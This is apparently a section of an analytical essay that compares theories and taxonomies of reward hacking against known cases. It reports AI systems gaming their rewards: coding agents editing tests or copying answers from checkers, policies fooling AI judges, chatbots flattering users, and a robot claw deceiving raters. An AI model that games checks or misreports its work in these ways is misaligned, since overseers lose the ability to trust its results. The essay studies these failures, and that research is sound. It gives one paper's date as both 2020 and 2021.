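All of these forecasting methods require somebody to have found the exploit already. A general theory could do more if it predicted exploits that nobody has seen. Researchers have published several classifications of reward hacking and proved theorems about when it is possible. Both can be tested against known cases such as the racing boat and the flattering chatbots.

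### Why the link between measure and goal breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by why the statistical link between a measure and a goal breaks down. They distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones.
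- *Extremal*: selection reaches states unlike those in which anyone observed the link. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer track the damage.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure does not act on the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

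Regressional failures are the easiest to predict, since any inexact measure produces them. With ordinary noise, they only make optimisation less useful than it looks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimising becomes either harmful or merely useless depending on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the source of the basketball example, notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The sudden falls that Pan and colleagues saw in their simulators fit that description.

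Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together, and the racing boat fits three of them. It is extremal because human players do not circle in the lagoon, so their games gave no evidence about what a high score means there. It is causal because hitting the targets raised the score without moving the boat around the course. It is adversarial because an agent rewarded for its score found a source of points that the designers had overlooked, much like the cobra breeders.

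Even an experiment may not distinguish the variants. Gao and colleagues suggest that long answers could result from a causal failure. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, even though making an answer longer does not make it more informative. They expected this failure to look the same as a regressional one in their data.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that regressional failures do not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection is convincing. By Manheim and Garrabrant's own account, an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so calling a failure adversarial identifies who caused it but not how it happened.

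### Applying the variants to coding agents

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tried to apply the four variants to Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which coding agents exploited the checkers of command-line tasks. Terminal-Wrench sorts the exploits into 11 categories, and Belenky and colleagues explicitly assign four of them to variants. They classify as extremal both hollow implementations and faked output, as adversarial reading the checker's source code to extract the expected answers, and as causal using a loophole in the stated constraints.

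These assignments are debatable. A hollow implementation satisfies the checker without doing the work. It looks causal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, because the agent sets the measure without affecting the goal. Copying answers from the checker looks causal for the same reason. Belenky and colleagues leave the labelling of individual runs to future work, so nobody knows how often two people would choose the same label. They argue that the labels matter because each variant calls for a different remedy, so people who disagree about the label would also disagree about the remedy.

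### Levels of exploitation

Wang and colleagues proposed the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* in their April 2026 survey of large models. It starts from the idea that a score compresses many things people care about, such as truth, tone and safety, into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may both end with the right answer, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. They add that policies and evaluators adapt to each other, which can preserve blind spots instead of removing them.

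The hypothesis sorts exploits into four levels by what the policy exploits.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface features that accompany high scores | Long answers, agreement, politeness |
| Representation | Checks that see only the final result | Invented reasoning, memorised answers |
| Evaluator | Blind spots of a judge or reward model | Manipulating a judge, concealing errors |
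| Environment | Tests, tools, logs and sensors | Rewriting tests, reward tampering, camera tricks |

Wang and colleagues claim that exploits move up these levels as policies become more capable. The known cases do not follow that order. The robot claw that fooled its human raters in 2017 was a simple simulated robot, but its exploit belongs to the environment level, where the survey lists camera tricks. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models with only 7 billion parameters rewrote their own tests. GPT-4o's flattery and the later habit of mentioning goblins are feature-level exploits, yet they came from some of the most capable models of their time.

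What a policy can reach seems to matter more than how capable it is. A chatbot without access to its tests cannot rewrite them, however capable it is. Capability more plausibly matters indirectly, because developers give capable agents more tools and so more ways to interfere with the environment.

Evaluator-level exploits also do not require the evaluator to adapt. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies learned to fool judges that stayed the same throughout training.

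### Sorting by symptom

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) sorts exploits into six categories, each with its own automatic detector.

| Category | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | High proxy reward with poor true performance |
| Reward tampering | Sudden jumps or other anomalies in the reward |
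| Proxy optimisation | A falling correlation between proxy and true reward |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the normal range |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward |

The researchers ran the detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with hacking. A later version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), also covers language models.

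These detectors cannot predict exploits, because they need a recording of the behaviour. Two also need the true reward, which designers usually cannot measure during training. The categories also overlap. "Proxy optimisation" could describe nearly every known case, and most researchers do not distinguish tampering from wireheading.

A single exploit can therefore be an extremal failure, a feature-level exploit and specification gaming. Pan and colleagues' error types would add a label for the designer's mistake, and the two forms of tampering would add one for what the agent changed. These labels may all be correct and still not help anyone predict the next exploit.

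### When two rewards are interchangeable

Theorems can address whether an exploit is possible at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner has the opposite preference, so the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it sometimes treats two choices as equal when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses a preference.

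That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.5 to 0.4, even though the owner prefers the second by 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with certain probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial, giving every policy the same value. Belenky and colleagues summarise the theorem as requiring one of the rewards to be constant, but that leaves out identical rankings.

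The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards define the same direction, some small step raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. If a designer wants an agent to go north but rewards it for going north-east, the agent can earn reward by heading slightly south of east.

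The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem. For a finite set of policies, however, there is a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line, which the original proof relied on but the theorem did not state. It also proves a counterpart of the main theorem for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment.

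The theorem correctly classes the proxies in the known exploits as hackable, but it also classes the harmless ones as hackable, because no game score, reward model or set of tests ranks every possible policy exactly as its designers would. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies and the true reward fell for five of them, so a forecaster who expected harm whenever two rewards were hackable would have been wrong about the other four. The theorem may not strictly apply to large neural networks, which cannot represent every policy in a complicated game.

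Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition counts a reversal even if no learner would ever encounter it. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even though a policy that did so might have low proxy reward and high true reward. They suggest weighting each reversal by how likely it is to come up in training. Exposure, which Lyu and colleagues measured four years later, applies much the same idea to particular exploits.

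### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a more specific prediction by assuming more about the world. In its model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all keep increasing. The proxy counts only some of them.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and earn more reward, so it would not yet have finished.

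For example, an optimiser might divide 10 units of effort between two tasks, spending *a* on the first and *b* on the second, where the true value is √*a* + √*b* and the proxy is √*a*.

| Units for *a* | Units for *b* | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If optimisation starts with one unit for *a*, the true value rises until the split is even and then falls below where it began, while the proxy rises throughout. The damage is limited in this example because *b* cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens if each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising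 revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising a proxy that counted any two of these eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

The true value peaks where an extra unit would add as much value if it went to *b* as if it went to *a*. In one of their remedies, which relies on this, the person regularly changes the proxy to reward whatever they currently care about most at the margin. They stop the optimisation once the attributes matter equally at the margin. In principle this also predicts when the harm begins, but the prediction requires knowing the true value function, and someone who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

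The prediction also depends on how much the attributes compete. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on approval left correctness almost unchanged instead of driving it to a minimum. A policy that learned to begin its answers with "Certainly" because a faulty checker rewarded it still reasoned properly, since the extra word barely interfered with the reasoning.

The resource can be time, as it was for the racing boat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give even a small reward to something useful only as a step towards the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward but sends the agent back to an unrewarding state for a very long time. Staying in the intermediate state gives a smaller immediate reward but a higher average reward, so the best policy for the proxy never leaves it. Unlike the more general theorems, this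 result identifies the kind of state an ideal maximiser will exploit.

### Employees, teachers and unmeasured work

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people much earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. In its main model, the burden of work on the employee depends only on total effort, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. Paying teachers by test results may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and paying factory workers by the piece may lead them to neglect quality or damage the machines.

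The case for rewarding one task therefore weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure some of the work well. A fixed wage relies on people doing part of the job without being paid extra for it. A reinforcement learner that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing from that reward, so the nearest equivalent for a language model is to stop training on the measure and rely on what the model already does.

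Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989. Their model explains why a teacher with such incentives would neglect whatever the test leaves out, but it does not predict that anyone would leak the answers.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI and try to rank the distortions before deployment. Let *w* be how much the designers value some quality of an answer, *r* the weight that the evaluator gives it, and λ the extent to which the evaluator, not the designers' aims, drives behaviour. The quality's distortion index is

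*D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ).

For a quality that the evaluator does not measure, *r* is zero and *D* is 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. Suppose the designers of a medical chatbot give weights of 0.4 to completeness, 0.4 to accuracy and 0.2 to concision, but the evaluator's weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With λ at 0.8, *D* is 2.0 for completeness, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.2 for concision. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, completeness gets 96% of the effort instead of the ideal 44%.

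This resembles the result of the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where training made medical answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. But the match was made in hindsight with invented weights, and Wang and Huang leave empirical tests to future work. They also treat an index of 1 as the line between too little effort and too much, which cannot be right in general. Effort taken from unmeasured qualities moves to measured ones, so even a measured quality with exactly the right weight can get too much. The index is safer for comparing qualities with each other.

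Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so an evaluation budget that only doubles will cover a smaller share of the interactions. The *SpecBench* results are consistent with this, since agents often wrote features that worked separately but failed together.

Finally, they conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing it well. If this threshold exists, it may be low, because the 7-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues trained on easy tests already wrote wrong programs that people found harder to read and check.

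### How the schemes do on the known cases

The table applies the schemes to ten artificial systems and the two philosophical machines. Researchers have given the italicised labels to that kind of behaviour. The other labels come from applying the published definitions. The fifth column lists what would lose out if resources were limited, following Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and the economists.

| Case | Goodhart variant | Compression level | Stress-test category | What should suffer | Did a scheme rank the exploit highly? |
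|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for points | Extremal, causal or adversarial | Feature | *Specification gaming* | Progress in the race | In part, as a rewarded stepping stone |
| Merging cars stop | Extremal | Feature | Proxy optimisation | The waiting passengers' time | No |
| NetHack agent hallucinates its goal | Causal | Environment | Specification gaming or wireheading | Nothing obvious | No |
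| Agent resets its own needs | Causal | *Environment* | Wireheading | Little, as there is time for both | No |
| Claw blocks the camera's view | Causal | *Environment* | Specification gaming | Real grasps | No |
| Chatbots write longer answers | *Causal* | *Feature* | Proxy optimisation | Concision | In part, as an over-rewarded quality |
| Chatbots agree with users | *Adversarial* | *Feature* | Proxy optimisation | Accuracy, when the user is wrong | In part, as an over-rewarded quality |
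| ChatGPT mentions goblins | Regressional | Feature | Proxy optimisation | Nothing obvious | No |
| Coding agents edit the tests | Causal or adversarial | *Environment* | Reward tampering | Honest work | No |
| Policy boasts to an AI judge | Extremal | *Evaluator* | Specification gaming | Correct answers | No |
| Person enters the experience machine | Causal | Environment | Wireheading | Real achievement | No |
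| Person enters the desire machine | None | None | None | Nothing, by their new desires | No |

Every classification can label every artificial case afterwards, partly because the labels are flexible. If its assumptions hold, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies beforehand that some reversal exists for each of the ten systems. The theories based on limited resources often identify what will suffer, but they rank broad qualities, such as length and accuracy, rather than particular exploits. No scheme predicts when any exploit will begin without knowledge of the true reward.

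Theories about optimal behaviour fail most clearly on the agents that could reset their own needs. These agents would have earned the most reward by pressing the reset and then solving the task, but most of them never learned the task.

### Searching for exploits before training

Classifications may be more useful for guiding a search than for making predictions. A designer who knew the causal variant could ask which events in CoastRunners score points without progress around the course, and would soon think of the returning targets. They could also ask whether an object might look grasped when it is not. But none of the categories would lead them to think of goblins.

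Deliberate searches can find exploits before anyone trains on the proxy. Terminal-Wrench prompted agents to look for hacks and collected 3,632 rewarded runs with exploits. Belenky and colleagues found a recurring pattern in these runs, in which agents inspected the checker and then exploited it, much as a careful person searching for exploits would.

Such a search may find more exploits than a developer can use. Thousands of successful hacks show that the checkers are weak, but not which hack a policy will learn without being asked to look for one. The exposure calculation by Lyu and colleagues usually did identify the exploit that took hold first. But their list of exploits came from earlier studies, and some of those exploits were discovered only because a training run went wrong.

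None of these searches was organised around the Goodhart variants or the compression levels, so they are good evidence that searching is useful but not that a particular classification improves the search. To test whether one does, researchers could give two teams the same scorers, give only one team the classification, and compare the exploits each team finds with those that policies later learn.

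It is also hard to say how often experts foresee exploits without searching for them systematically. Dharna and colleagues drew their 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, many of whom were surprised by systems they knew well. But people seldom tell anecdotes about exploits they expected and prevented, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often experts foresee them.

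### What the cases share and where they differ

In each artificial case, the scorer left out something the designers cared about, and the learner could either already reach the resulting exploit or work towards it through smaller rewards. The cases differ in how the exploit's reward compares with the reward for doing the task as intended.

In the boat and merging-car cases, the exploit earned more reward than the behaviour the designers wanted. Anyone who knew the scoring rule and the environment could have worked this out, and a better optimiser would have been more likely to use the exploit. The cases where a reward model overvalues length or agreement are similar.

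An exploit can also receive the same reward as the intended behaviour. Human raters approved of the claw's fake grasp as readily as a real one, and a lookup table passes the same tests as a correct program. In such cases, predicting which behaviour a learner will adopt requires studying the learner as well as the reward.

Some exploits, such as constantly resetting a need or boasting to a judge that rejects many boasts, earn less reward than doing the task honestly. A learner adopts them because it seldom succeeds at the honest task, so calculating the best policy for the proxy gives the wrong forecast. Making the honest task easier may remove the exploit without any change to the scorer, as it did with the judges when the mathematics problems were easy.

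The desire machine differs from all of these because it changes the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's variants, the theorem about hackable rewards and the model of omitted attributes all compare a proxy with a fixed true objective, so they can describe the experience machine but not the desire machine, which makes a person want whatever they already have. A chatbot that gradually taught its users to prefer flattery would raise the same difficulty, because its designers would have to decide whether the users' earlier or later preferences were the true objective.
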